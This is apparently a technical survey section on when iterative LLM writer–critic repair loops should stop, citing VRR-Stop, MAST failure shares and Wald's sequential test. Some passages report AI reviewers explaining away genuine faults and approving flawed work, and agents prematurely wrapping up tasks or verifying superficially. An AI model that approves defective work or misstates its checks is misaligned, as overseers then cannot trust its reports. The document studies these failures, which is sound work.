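According to *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026), loops in which a writer and a critic alternate usually run for a fixed number of rounds and return the last draft. But the right number of rounds depends on the author. With *L* = 100 and *c* = 2, the 70% author's first three revisions are worth 11, 3.3 and 1.0 units, so only the first two are worth more than they cost. The 30% author should make three revisions and the 95% author none. Requiring three rounds from the 95% author would raise its average cost per draft from 5 units to 20.

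*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* proposes deciding when to stop by measuring how much the meaning changes between consecutive drafts, instead of counting rounds. This can avoid revisions that change nothing. But similar drafts can mean either that the work is finished or that the agent writing it can't find the fault.

### Rising pass rates and falling quality

The share of drafts the reviewer passes is *f* + *J*·*Q*. If *f* and *r* stay constant and *J* is positive, this pass rate moves in the same direction as the true quality *Q*, but by a smaller amount. With the reviewer in the running example, a 10-point drop in quality lowers the pass rate by 5 points.

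Quality and the pass rate can move in opposite directions only if the reviewer's error rates change. Suppose quality falls from 81% to 75% while *f*, the share of defective work the reviewer accepts, rises from 0.30 to 0.60. The pass rate then rises from 70.5% to 75%. Such a rise in *f* is plausible in a repair loop because the author fixes the defects the reviewer points out, so a growing share of the remaining defects are ones the reviewer can't detect.

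Wu and colleagues describe a case in which a repair replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. A model correctly answered a school mathematics problem with $75, but only four of eight reviews accepted the answer. The repair used a copy of the problem in which the experimenters had changed "every 10 minutes" to "every 17 minutes", so the revised answer was $40. Six of eight reviews accepted it, even though the reviewer saw the original problem. In 55% of the 500 problems tested, a repair turned a correct answer into a wrong one at some point. For 24% of those repairs, a majority of the reviews accepted the wrong answer.

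A pass rate can also miss security problems that repairs introduce. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) studied language models that repeatedly repaired infrastructure code, which sets up servers and networks. The pass rate reached 83.1% after three rounds and 83.4% after four, then fell to 82.6%. About a quarter of the revisions introduced a security regression, with a peak of 29.5% between the second and third rounds. Later revisions often reversed these regressions, but an orchestrator that used only the pass rate could have stopped before that happened.

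### How VRR-Stop decides

Wu and colleagues propose VRR-Stop (VRR stands for verify, repair, repeat), a method for deciding after each review whether another repair is likely to help. It uses four error parameters, *f*, *r*, α and β, and the share of first drafts that are correct.

The reviewer first judges the same draft eight times, and Bayes' rule is used to update the belief that the draft is correct after each verdict. For the 70% author and the running reviewer, four acceptances out of eight give a belief of 0.44, and five give 0.88. One vote matters this much because the method treats the votes as independent, although a model that misjudges a draft once will often misjudge it again.

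The orchestrator then calculates how much one more repair would change the chance that the draft is correct:

(1 − *b*)α − *b*β.

At a belief of 0.44, the expected gain from a repair is 29 percentage points, so the loop sends the draft back. At 0.88, a repair would lose 1.6 points on average, so the loop ships the draft. Wu and colleagues set the minimum gain required for a repair, which represents the cost of a round, to zero in their experiments.

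If the orchestrator chooses repair, it predicts the state of the next draft before seeing any new votes. Its belief goes from 0.44 to 0.44 × 0.9 + 0.56 × 0.6, or 0.73. The next eight votes update this number, so evidence from earlier rounds carries over. If five of the eight votes are to accept the revised draft, the belief rises to 0.90 and the orchestrator ships the draft. Otherwise, the loop continues until the belief crosses the boundary or the rounds run out.

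The reviewer's error rates affect how well the orchestrator can tell which side of the boundary α/(α + β) a draft is on. They do not change the boundary itself, because whether a repair helps depends on the author and the actual state of the draft. One reviewer in the experiments had *f* = 0.36 and *r* = 0.61. If it judged a draft from the 70% author eight times, the belief would be 0.83 after eight acceptances and 0.60 after eight refusals. Both are below the running boundary of 0.857, so the votes could not change the decision.

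### Tests of VRR-Stop

In the main experiment, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B wrote, reviewed and repaired answers to 500 problems from GSM8K. To make the repairs dangerous, Wu and colleagues changed a number or condition in the repairer's copy of each problem. The reviewer and the final marking used the original problem. In the first round, repair fixed 32% of wrong answers and broke 79% of correct ones, which puts the boundary at 0.29.

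| Policy | Final answers correct | Average repair rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
| Repair until a majority of votes accept | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Repair until at least 85% of votes accept | 56.2% | 1.92 |
| One forced round | 24.6% | 1 |
| Five forced rounds | 11.6% | 5 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |

VRR-Stop scored 60.6 points higher than five forced rounds of repair, but only 2.2 points higher than no repair (95% confidence interval −0.4 to +4.8). Requiring more votes for acceptance did much worse than requiring a majority, because each extra refusal triggered a repair that was likely to break a correct answer.

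The stopping rule did slightly worse with the true error rates (69.4%) than with estimated ones. Better estimates should not make a correct model perform worse, so the four parameters probably leave out something important about these loops.

The same model had a more favourable setting when it repaired answers using the original problem. There, α was 0.42 and β was 0.02, and five forced rounds raised accuracy on 200 problems from 74.0% to 87.5%. VRR-Stop reached only 84.5% because it stopped early.

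Both settings show that first-round rates can predict later rounds poorly. In the favourable setting, the recursion predicts 94% accuracy after five rounds, but the measured accuracy was 87.5%. The repair rate had fallen from 0.42 in the first round to 0.03 in the fifth, probably because the easily repaired mistakes were gone. In the setting with altered problems, the recursion predicts that accuracy will settle at 29%, but it fell to 11.6%.

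Wu and colleagues also tried a strong reviewer, with *J* = 0.805, on GSM8K. Five forced rounds still lowered accuracy from 72.7% to 9.7%. A loop that revises every draft does not use the reviewer's verdicts, so a better reviewer can help it only through better feedback. The stopping rule with the true rates kept accuracy at 66.3%, much better than forced repair but still worse than no repair.

Another experiment tested what happens when repairs first help and then do harm. The first drafts had a tight length limit, so many were unfinished and only 45% were correct. Two repairs raised accuracy to 87%. From the third round on, the repairer received altered problems, and accuracy fell to 12% by the sixth. VRR-Stop finished at 69.3%, far below the 87% peak, because it relies on rates measured in the first round and looks only one repair ahead. A control that wrote fresh answers stayed between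 47% and 85%.

### When the reviewer is almost uninformative

With Llama 3 8B, whose *J* as a reviewer was only 0.03, VRR-Stop with estimated rates reduced the share of correct answers from 80.3% without repair to 22.3%. The rule with the true rates stayed at 80.3% because it made no harmful repairs.

The cause was a bad estimate of *r*. VRR-Stop estimates the reviewer's error rates from the pattern of votes, without knowing which answers are correct. This works only if correct and defective answers receive noticeably different votes, and here they received almost the same ones. The estimate of *r* got worse with more data, falling from 0.27 with 120 problems to 0.077 with 300, when the true value was 0.609.

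A correct answer typically received about three acceptances and five refusals from this reviewer. With the true rates, those votes are uninformative and the belief stays at 0.80. With the estimated *r*, a refusal looks like strong evidence of a defect, and the belief drops to about 0.002. Even though the boundary was only 0.05, the orchestrator therefore sent correct answers to a repairer that broke 94% of them. (Wu and colleagues write that the error inflated the belief, but their own update formula gives the opposite result, which also fits the excessive repairs.)

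Large estimation errors don't always matter. For Mistral 7B, the estimate of *f* was too low by 0.66, but VRR-Stop finished within 0.3 points of the version given the true rates, because the error rarely changed the decision. In simulations, estimation errors reversed the decision 18.3% of the time when *J* was at most 0.15 and the expected gain or loss from a repair was at most 10 points. They reversed it only 1.4% of the time when *J* was above 0.4 or the expected change was above 30 points. Llama is an exception, because estimation error changed its decision even though the expected loss from a repair was about 74 points.

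### Keeping the best version so far

Most repair loops overwrite the old draft. An orchestrator that keeps the old draft can return to it if the revision looks worse.

The 95% author's refused drafts show how much this can help. The earlier advice was to ship them, on the assumption that a revised draft would ship without review. The next table gives the probability that the shipped work is correct if the orchestrator can review the revision.

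| Policy after the first refusal | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ship the refused draft | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Revise once and ship | 0.853 | 0.684 |
| Revise, and revise again if the reviewer refuses | 0.898 | 0.776 |
| Revise, and return to the original if the reviewer refuses | 0.894 | 0.843 |

With β at 0.1, returning to the original adds 4.9 points, worth 4.9 units, for a round cost of 2. VRR-Stop with this round cost would have shipped the draft immediately, because it includes the gain from one repair but not the value of reviewing the result. With β at 0.3, overwriting the original does harm, and keeping it avoids almost all of that harm. These figures assume that the reviewer's errors on the two versions are independent. The benefit shrinks if the reviewer makes the same false objection to both.

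VRR-Guard, the fallback that Wu and colleagues propose for unreliable estimates, also keeps the best version so far unless a new one gets at least five more acceptances from the eight votes. A draft with four or more acceptances can therefore never be replaced, so the method behaves much like no repair.

| Author and reviewer | *J* | No repair | Five rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
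| Qwen 3B, original problems | 0.39 | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3B, altered problems | 0.46 | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 7B, altered problems | 0.23 | 87.5% | 7.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B, altered problems | 0.18 | 50.7% | 4.7% | 46.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, altered problems | 0.03 | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the Llama case, keeping whichever version had the most votes, with no required margin, scored 45 points lower than VRR-Guard. The margin helped much less in other settings, and in some it lowered accuracy by up to 4 points.

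VRR-Guard limits the damage but doesn't save rounds, because its published procedure continues to the round limit before shipping the best version. At the running example's prices, five rounds cost 10 units. Qwen 3B's gain of 4.2 points on altered problems is worth only 4.2 units, so skipping repair would have been the better policy.

Deciding when to stop is simpler if the orchestrator can measure quality directly. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, had three models repeatedly improve programs and kept the best version so far. Programs that failed their tests scored zero, and those that passed scored higher if they used less time and memory. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose steadily.

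Hammar and colleagues prove that the best policy in this setting uses the same score threshold in every round. The best score so far can never fall, and higher scores leave less room for improvement. If another round isn't worth running now, it won't be worth running later either, so looking one round ahead is enough to decide whether to stop. VRR-Stop lacks this guarantee because a repair can make its current draft worse.

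On 50 new problems, the threshold balanced quality and cost better than any fixed count from one to six rounds. This was true for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1, at all four values Hammar and colleagues placed on quality. The best fixed count changed with that value, as expected from the running example.

*Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026) describes a system that keeps the answer its judge rates highest, and claims that a retry therefore never degrades the final answer. A retry can't lower the judge's score for the final answer, but it can replace a correct answer with a wrong one that the judge rates higher.

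Protecting the old version can also block useful repairs. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) compared two loops in 540 runs on short programs. One accepted every readable patch, while the other accepted only patches that passed additional tests and otherwise kept the last version that had passed. The stricter loop eliminated the observed damage to programs that started out correct, but it repaired fewer of the defective ones and missed the success criterion set in advance.

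*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) tested up to three rounds of correction on six benchmarks. After one round, replacing an answer only if the new one scored higher gave better accuracy than always replacing it, with both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Most of the gain came from that round under either rule. When answers were always replaced, Qwen3-4B kept improving in later rounds, while Qwen3-8B peaked at the second round and then declined slightly.

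### Do current models show the same decline?

The collapses that Wu and colleagues report are weak evidence about ordinary repairs by current models. They used small models from 2024 to write and review the work, and the highest damage rates, including the 0.94 quoted earlier, come from loops in which the repairer received the wrong problem. A real agent can lose part of its instructions in a similar way, for example if a summary omits a condition, but presumably not in every round. Their paper is also a preprint, and its model treats work as either correct or defective.

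Gao and colleagues found a milder decline without altering the task. They had Qwen2.5-7B repair 30 short programs and required it to revise each one three times, giving it accurate, up-to-date reports of test failures. After one revision, 82.0% of the programs were correct. After two, only 67.3% were, although 84.7% had been correct at some point, so the revisions had broken many programs that were once correct.

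Outdated feedback made the model much more likely to break correct programs. When Gao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-14B a correct program and a current test report, it broke the program in 4 of 135 trials, compared with 34 of 135 when the report described an earlier, defective version. An orchestrator can prevent this with little overhead by recording which version each report describes and discarding reports on older ones.

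Newer coding agents can improve greatly over several rounds when the feedback is good and the tasks are hard. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 long programming tasks in *LongCLI-Bench* and returned the test results after each attempt. Over three attempts, the share of tasks solved rose from 15% to 40% for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 16.7% to 55% for Claude Opus 4.6. Even if no revision broke a solved task, Claude's gain requires an average repair rate of about 0.27 per round. If β were 0.05, the break-even level above which revision starts to do harm would be 0.84, far above the 0.55 Claude reached.

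Some attempts still broke existing functions. Claude Opus 4.6 preserved all of them on 95% of tasks after the second attempt and 90% after the third. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the share rose from 95% to 100%. With 20 tasks, each change is a single task, so these results don't establish a trend. Feng and colleagues suggest that later attempts sometimes change more of the code and so risk breaking more of it.

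In other tests, extra rounds mostly stop helping. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) gave Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 four rounds on each of 55 software issues. The gain per round shrank towards zero, partly because the remaining issues were fewer and harder. *RefineBench* (2025) found that when nobody told the models what to fix, most models' scores fell by up to 2.5 points over several turns, while commercial reasoning models gained up to 2.6 points. Explicit feedback helped much more, except with the smaller models.

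The newest agents still break working code. In *TensorBench* (2026), 16.1% of patches by Claude 4.7 and 23.6% of those by Codex 5.5 broke at least one existing test, compared with 27.1% for Claude 4.6. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), where agents handled successive requests on the same code, breaking something that already worked accounted for 25% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 31% of Claude Opus 5.5's. Across all the models, 1,111 of 1,329 such cases broke behaviour that the agent had added for an earlier request. Neither benchmark measures β in a review loop, because the agents were carrying out requests rather than answering objections to correct work.

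Whether a current model should revise at all can depend on how thoroughly it has already checked its work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 reviewed their own programs, and the extra review helped Codex but not Claude. Claude took 86 seconds on average to write a first draft, compared with 39 for Codex. The study suggests that Claude had already caught most of the errors that a second reading could find.

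## Verdicts that end the loop too early

A repair loop usually ends when the reviewer accepts the draft or declares further work hopeless. Either verdict is a premature stop verdict if, given the true state of the draft, further rounds would have been worth running. A premature stop verdict can be a false "done", which ships defective work, or an unwarranted "give up", which ends the loop with nothing to ship. If no further rounds would be worth running, stopping is justified even if the work is still imperfect.

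Suppose the reviewer accepts a defective draft when the orchestrator could have requested one revision and shipped the result. This acceptance is a false "done" because the revision would have produced a net gain of α*L* − *c*, or 58 units in the running example (α = 0.6, *L* = 100, *c* = 2). If the author could repair only 1% of such defects, the revision would gain 1 unit and cost 2, so stopping would be right even though the reviewer's verdict was wrong.

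Whether the loop should give up also depends on *D*, the loss from ending with nothing. Suppose the draft is defective and the running reviewer (*f* = 0.30, *r* = 0.20) will check one last revision. A successful repair passes 80% of the time and avoids the loss of *D*. A failed repair passes 30% of the time, and the loop then loses *L* instead of *D*. If *D* is 60, the round is worth running when the repair rate α is at least 0.23, so giving up at α = 0.6 is a mistake. If a person can take over for 20, *D* falls to 20 and the break-even repair rate rises to 0.65. Giving up at α = 0.6 is then justified, even though the author had a 60% chance of fixing the defect.

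### Acceptance is final

A false accept ends the loop, so no later step can correct the error. After a false reject, the draft stays in the loop, where a later review can accept it or a later revision can undo any damage. VRR-Stop's one-step stopping rule ignores this difference because it compares the current draft only with its next revision.

To include the later rounds, let *x* be the probability that the loop eventually ships correct work if the current, unreviewed draft is correct, and *y* the same probability if it is defective. If the orchestrator follows every verdict and has no cap on rounds, then

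*x* = (1 − *r*) + *r*[(1 − β)*x* + β*y*]

*y* = (1 − *f*)[α*x* + (1 − α)*y*].

In the first equation, the draft is already correct. It stays correct if the reviewer accepts it, but a refusal leads to a revision that could break it. In the second, the draft is defective and can become correct only if the reviewer refuses it.

With β = 0.1, *x* is 0.990 and *y* is 0.577, so the 70% author's final work is correct 86.6% of the time. The reviewer wrongly accepts 30% of the 30% of first drafts that are defective, which accounts for 9 of the 13.4 percentage points of failure. The other 4.4 points are defects that the reviewer accepts later, after a revision has introduced them or failed to fix them.

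The later rounds also change the loss from each error. A correct draft that the reviewer rejects still leads to correct work 94.8% of the time, so a false reject loses 7.9 units, including the extra revisions. A defective draft would have led to correct work 82.5% of the time if rejected, so a false accept loses 79.2 units. A false accept therefore loses about 10 times as much as a false reject, compared with 5 times when the loop ships after one revision, which raises the break-even belief from 0.83 to 0.91.

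The belief after the first acceptance, 0.86, lies between those two thresholds. Revising the accepted draft once and then shipping it would slightly lower the chance of correct work, to 85.8%, so the one-step rule ships the draft immediately. Revising it and letting the loop continue would raise the chance to 93.1%, at a cost of 2.8 units. The one-step rule therefore accepts too soon. The gain comes from the extra review, since a second, independent review of the unchanged draft would do equally well.

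A stricter reviewer makes fewer of these irreversible errors. With *f* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.50, the final work is correct 96.8% of the time, but the average number of revisions rises from 0.5 to 1.6. The strict reviewer costs less overall as long as a round costs less than about 9.7 units.

### Strict early, lenient late

These results assume that the loop can continue until the reviewer accepts. The next table gives the share of final work that is correct when the orchestrator limits the number of revisions and ships the last one without review. It includes a more destructive author, with β = 0.5.

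| Revisions allowed | Lenient, β = 0.1 | Strict, β = 0.1 | Lenient, β = 0.5 | Strict, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.2% | **83.6%** | **75.6%** | 69.6% |
| 2 | 84.8% | **89.7%** | **80.1%** | 77.4% |
| 3 | 86.0% | **92.8%** | 81.9% | **82.3%** |
| 5 | 86.5% | **95.4%** | 83.0% | **88.2%** |
| No cap | 86.6% | **96.8%** | 83.2% | **93.8%** |

When revision breaks half of the correct drafts sent back (β = 0.5) and only one revision is allowed, the strict reviewer does slightly worse than no review, which would ship correct work 70% of the time. The reviewer rejects half of the correct drafts, so 55.1% of the drafts it rejects are correct, and revision lowers that share to 54.5%. With no cap, revision breaks correct drafts at the same rate, but the strict reviewer returns 95% of the broken ones for repair.

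The acceptance threshold should therefore depend on the number of rounds left. With three revisions and β = 0.5, using the strict setting for the first two reviews and the lenient setting for the third gives 83.2%, better than using either setting throughout. The advantage is small enough that the cost of rounds can outweigh it. At 2 units per round, the mixed schedule costs 19.4 units per task and the lenient setting costs 19.2.

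The case for strictness also depends on the reviewer judging each version independently. At the opposite extreme, the reviewer gives the same verdict on every correct version of a given task and the same verdict on every defective version. The strict reviewer then rejects every version on 47.5% of tasks, and those tasks always run to the cap. If the cap is high and the orchestrator ships the last draft, the strict reviewer's lead at β = 0.1 shrinks from about 10 points to 5 (90.0% against 84.8%). At β = 0.5, the lenient reviewer leads 80.4% to 75.2%. Real reviewers fall between these extremes.

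Some systems also carry a mistaken refusal into later attempts. *Viva La Vida* (2026) studies a system that searches for proofs of open problems and keeps past critiques as memory. It likens storing a mistaken refusal to an attack that plants false information in an agent's memory, except that the false information comes from the system's own verifier. Because open problems have no known answer to check against, later rounds may repeat the mistake.

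### False accepts in the TikZ loop

Reux and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of false accepts ending a repair loop. They gave Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model 100 requests to change TikZ diagrams and ran each request three times, with up to five rounds per run. The loop stopped early only if the reviewer awarded full marks. Human annotators rated the resulting diagrams from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as perfect.

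When Gemini reviewed its own edits using the images, the code or both, it accepted between 82% and 97% of the perfect ones, but between 24% and 32% of all the edits it accepted were not perfect. When Qwen reviewed its own edits, about 70% of those it accepted were not perfect. These figures use the cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of error, which was nearly always the maximum score. The orchestrator could not fix this by raising the cut-off, because the reviewers gave full marks to many flawed diagrams.

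To find out how much accurate verdicts would help, Reux and colleagues built a reviewer that compared each new diagram with ones that annotators had already rated as perfect. It returned a score but no feedback. With this reviewer, Gemini went from about 75 perfect edits to as many as 85. The best ordinary reviewer added only two perfect edits, according to the results section, although the abstract reports that Gemini gained five from feedback.

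No deployed system could use this reviewer, since it needs examples of the right answer. For Gemini, it shows a gain from accurate stopping of about ten edits in a hundred. Some of that gain may come from avoiding false rejects, but the ordinary reviewers rejected few perfect edits, so false accepts probably explain most of the difference.

Another artificial reviewer always replied that the edit had not been applied, which in effect forced a revision every round. This helped Qwen, which started with 20 to 24 perfect edits, and hurt Gemini. The break-even level α/(α + β) predicts this pattern if Qwen started below its own level and Gemini started above its own.

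Many false accepts of Qwen's work were probably not premature stops, since most revisions in a sample of 138 left the diagram's quality unchanged, mainly because Qwen failed to apply the feedback. Reux and colleagues recommend conservative stopping, and suggest using the reviewer mainly as a critic for weak authors and to stop the loop selectively for strong ones. The evidence covers only two models and one drawing language, but the recommendation agrees with the chain calculation when rounds use few resources and β is low.

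### How often agents stop too early

Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) classified failures in seven systems that combine several language-model agents. Their taxonomy, MAST, has 14 kinds of failure, four of which concern stopping or checking. The shares below come from the October 2025 revision, which covers 1,642 runs.

| Kind of failure | Share of recorded failures |
|---|---|
| Stopping before the task is complete | 6.2% |
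| Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |

Agents failed to recognise when to stop twice as often as they stopped early. But missing and incorrect checks, which account for another 17.3% of failures, can also let a defective draft end the loop. The taxonomy does not distinguish agents that wrongly declared the work done from agents that gave up without good reason. Its percentages are shares of failures, not of runs, so they don't show how likely a loop is to end too soon. *Maat* (2026), which proposes fixed rules for checking agents' work, omits the percentages because they differ between revisions of the taxonomy's paper.

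Cemri, Pan and colleagues report that in one of these systems, giving the agent acting as chief executive the final say raised success by 9.4%, while adding a check against the overall goal raised it by 15.6%. These systems predate current models, so it is clearer that the problem exists than how often it occurs now.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to newer agents that carry out investigations. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. The link between bad checks and failure is partly a matter of definition, since any run that approved a wrong final answer contains a bad check. The 50% rate in GPT-OSS-120B's successful runs is more surprising.

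Agreement among agents can also end work too soon. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined multi-round discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and lists premature consensus and ignored corrections among the causes. Its classification is meant to help developers detect such failures early. The study left out successful discussions, so it does not show how often early agreement is harmless.

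An engineer at Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports that Claude was a lenient reviewer in early runs of a system that built whole applications. It found genuine faults, then explained them away as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious bugs. The engineer read the reviewer's logs for verdicts he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions, repeating this several times before its grading seemed reasonable. He found it much easier to make a separate reviewer sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

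Two other changes made a false "done" less likely. Before each stage, the author and the reviewer agreed in writing on what would count as finished. The reviewer then graded several criteria, and a low grade on any one failed the stage, so good design could not make up for a broken feature.

A rule that rejects work if any criterion fails can produce many false rejects. One stage had 27 test criteria. If a reviewer wrongly failed each of them 1% of the time, independently, it would reject 24% of correct work. At a 5% error rate, it would reject 75%.

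The account reports no error rates, and its main comparison is between one application built by the full system and one built by a single agent. The single agent delivered a game maker in which the game did not respond to the controls. The full system's version was playable but cost over 20 times as much. With the later Opus 4.6, the engineer found the reviewer worth its cost only for work that the authoring agent could not reliably do alone.

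Author agents can also end work early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up tasks as it seemed to approach the limit on how much text it could process. Starting a fresh agent with notes on the work so far solved this. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped behaving this way, and the engineer removed the restarts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the same case to argue that developers should keep questioning such workarounds, because new models can make them obsolete.

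### When the rounds run out

Honegumi RAG Assistant caps revisions at two. With that cap, the lenient reviewer and β = 0.1, 12% of the running example's tasks reach a third draft. That draft is correct with probability 0.73, about the same as a first draft. The orchestrator can approve it, return an earlier version or report failure.

Approving the third draft unreviewed is better than reporting failure only if *D* is above 27. If the draft is reviewed first, it is correct with probability 0.88 if it passes and 0.43 if it fails. Reporting failure on a refused draft is then better than approving it if *D* is below 57. If a person can take over at a cost of 20, handing over all third drafts is better than approving them all unreviewed. Reviewing them and handing over only the refused ones saves about 5 more units each time the loop reaches the cap, while a whole round costs only 2. The last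 review is therefore worth doing unless the system has to ship something whatever the verdict.

Returning an earlier version makes little sense if the reviewer gives only pass-or-fail verdicts. By the time the loop reaches the cap, the reviewer has rejected both earlier drafts. The first has a 0.29 probability of being correct and the second 0.42, so the unreviewed third is the most likely of the three to be correct. Scores, repeated votes or a person's judgement can change that ranking. The engineer at Anthropic regularly preferred a web design from the middle of a run to the final one, even though later designs tended to be better overall.

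Some loops return a draft that the reviewer has rejected. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, had a small mathematics model review its own solutions and start over after each rejection. If it rejected eight in a row, the loop returned the eighth anyway. The loop scored 77.9% on the MATH problems, compared with 78.8% for a single attempt with the same amount of randomness and 80.2% for a single attempt with no randomness.

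The difference from the first baseline may be noise, but a loop that gains nothing from up to eight attempts has a nearly uninformative reviewer. No rule for the cap can make up for that. Wang and colleagues give two examples of the reviewer's errors on one problem, counting the ways to pair one of four bowls with one of four glasses. It accepted the answer 1 and rejected the correct answer, 16.

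The orchestrator should record why the loop stopped, whatever it returns. Honegumi RAG Assistant puts a script that reached the cap in the same output field as one that passed review, and only a separate note distinguishes them. A program that reads only the script will treat both as approved.

The same applies when a review fails for technical reasons, such as a lost connection. Honegumi RAG Assistant then approves the script, whereas the proof-search system in *Viva La Vida* counts the failure as a refusal and requires every reviewer to accept. If three reviewers must agree and each call independently fails 10% of the time, 27% of drafts are refused regardless of their quality.

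A failed call gives no information about the draft, so the belief should not change. The orchestrator should normally repeat the call or, if it cannot, compare the unchanged belief with the threshold. In the uncapped loop, where the threshold is 0.91, it would then ship a first draft from the 95% author and revise one from the 70% author.

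## Asking for another review or escalating

Before accepting a draft or sending it back for revision, the orchestrator can request another review. This takes fewer resources than a full round because the author doesn't revise the draft. Like the first review, it is useful only if some possible verdict would change what the orchestrator does next.

Suppose the orchestrator can either ship the draft or revise it once and then ship it. At the running example's rates (α = 0.6, β = 0.1, *L* = 100, *c* = 2), revising first gains 58 − 70*b* units over shipping immediately, so the break-even belief is *b* = 0.83. The table shows the value of a second, independent review by the running example's reviewer (*f* = 0.30, *r* = 0.20).

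| Draft | Belief now | After another acceptance | After another refusal | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% author, accepted | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| 70% author, refused | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 95% author, accepted | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 95% author, refused | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 4.3 |

In the first row, the second reviewer refuses 27% of the time. A refusal lowers the belief to 0.64, where revising gains 13.2 units, so the review is worth 0.27 × 13.2, or 3.6 units. In the second row, the orchestrator would revise the draft whatever the second reviewer decided, so the review is worth nothing. For the 95% author, a second review is worth something only after a refusal, because the belief is then just above the threshold, whereas after an acceptance it is well above it.

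With this reviewer, a single verdict can change the decision only if the belief is between 0.64 and 0.94. If a review costs 1 unit, it is worth requesting when the belief is between 0.68 and 0.92. If it costs more than 5 units, it is never worth requesting.

### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the general procedure during the Second World War. Each verdict changes the odds by some factor, here 2.67 for an acceptance and 0.29 for a refusal, and his sequential test multiplies these factors. The loop requests more reviews while the product stays between two boundaries, accepts if it reaches the upper one, and refuses if it reaches the lower one.

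If the orchestrator wants a false-accept rate of at most about *f*′ and a false-reject rate of at most about *r*′, the boundaries are:

- accept when the product reaches (1 − *r*′)/*f*′;
- refuse when it falls to *r*′/(1 − *f*′).

The same expressions give the effect of a single verdict, so the test acts like a better reviewer made from repeated calls to a worse one. Any sequence of verdicts that reaches the upper boundary is at least (1 − *r*′)/*f*′ times as likely for a correct draft as for a defective one, so the test is at least that many times as likely to accept a correct draft as a defective one.

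For *f*′ = 5% and *r*′ = 10%, the boundaries are 18 and 0.105. Three acceptances in a row give a product of 19, so the orchestrator accepts. Two refusals in a row give 0.08, so it refuses. While the product is between the boundaries, it asks for another review. The actual error rates are 4.0% and 6.8%, lower than the targets because the product usually overshoots a boundary. Drafts from the 70% author need 4.9 reviews on average. To meet both targets, a panel of fixed size would need nine reviews and would accept a draft with at least six acceptances. Wald's test saves reviews because it stops early on clear cases, and no test with the same two error rates needs fewer on average.

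Error targets leave out the author's accuracy and the costs. An orchestrator that knows both can instead set thresholds on its belief that the draft is correct. If each review costs 1 unit, the orchestrator reviews the 70% author's draft when that belief is between 0.68 and 0.92. The first draft starts at 0.70, so it gets a review. A refusal leads to a revision, and an acceptance leads to a second review. The orchestrator ships the draft after two acceptances.

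That range allows for only one further review. Allowing for more can widen it, because two verdicts together may cross a threshold that neither could cross alone.

### Voting rules are thresholds

If several equally reliable reviewers judge a draft independently, the belief depends only on how many accept. Requiring a minimum number of acceptances therefore sets a threshold on the belief. The table gives the results for the 70% author.

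| Rule | False accepts | False rejects | Precision | Drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 30% | 20% | 0.86 | 65% |
| At least one of two | 51% | 4% | 0.81 | 83% |
| Both of two | 9% | 36% | 0.94 | 48% |
| At least two of three | 22% | 10% | 0.91 | 69% |
| All three | 3% | 49% | 0.98 | 37% |

Majority voting among three reviewers reduces both kinds of error, but whether it is the right rule depends on the acceptance threshold. The orchestrator's belief that a draft is good is 0.826 after two acceptances and one refusal, and 0.34 after one acceptance and two refusals. Majority voting is right if the threshold is between these two values. If the threshold is higher, the orchestrator should require all three acceptances.

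Counting votes equally also discards information when reviewers differ. At the error rates Mahmud measured on hardware designs, an acceptance from GPT-4.1 mini multiplies the odds that the work is correct by 18, almost as much as three acceptances from the reviewer in the running example. Its rejection is weaker evidence, multiplying the odds by 0.55. Multiplying the odds by each reviewer's own factors weights each verdict properly, whereas an equal vote would let GPT-4.1 mini's many false rejections outvote better evidence.

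### Requiring several acceptances in a row

A theorem in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* gives the exact cost of unanimity in a resampling loop. It assumes that each draft must pass *t* checks, that the checks are independent once it is known whether the draft is correct, and that the loop starts afresh after a rejection. The odds that an accepted draft is defective are then

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [*f*/(1 − *r*)]^*t*.

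Each check multiplies these odds by *f*/(1 − *r*), or 0.375 in the running example, so an extra check helps whenever the reviewer's discrimination *J* is above zero. The price is paid in drafts. A correct draft passes all *t* checks with probability (1 − *r*)^*t*, so the loop needs

1 / [*p*(1 − *r*)^*t* + (1 − *p*)*f*^*t*]

attempts on average. The next table assumes that writing a draft and checking it once each cost 1 unit, and that the orchestrator stops checking a draft at its first refusal.

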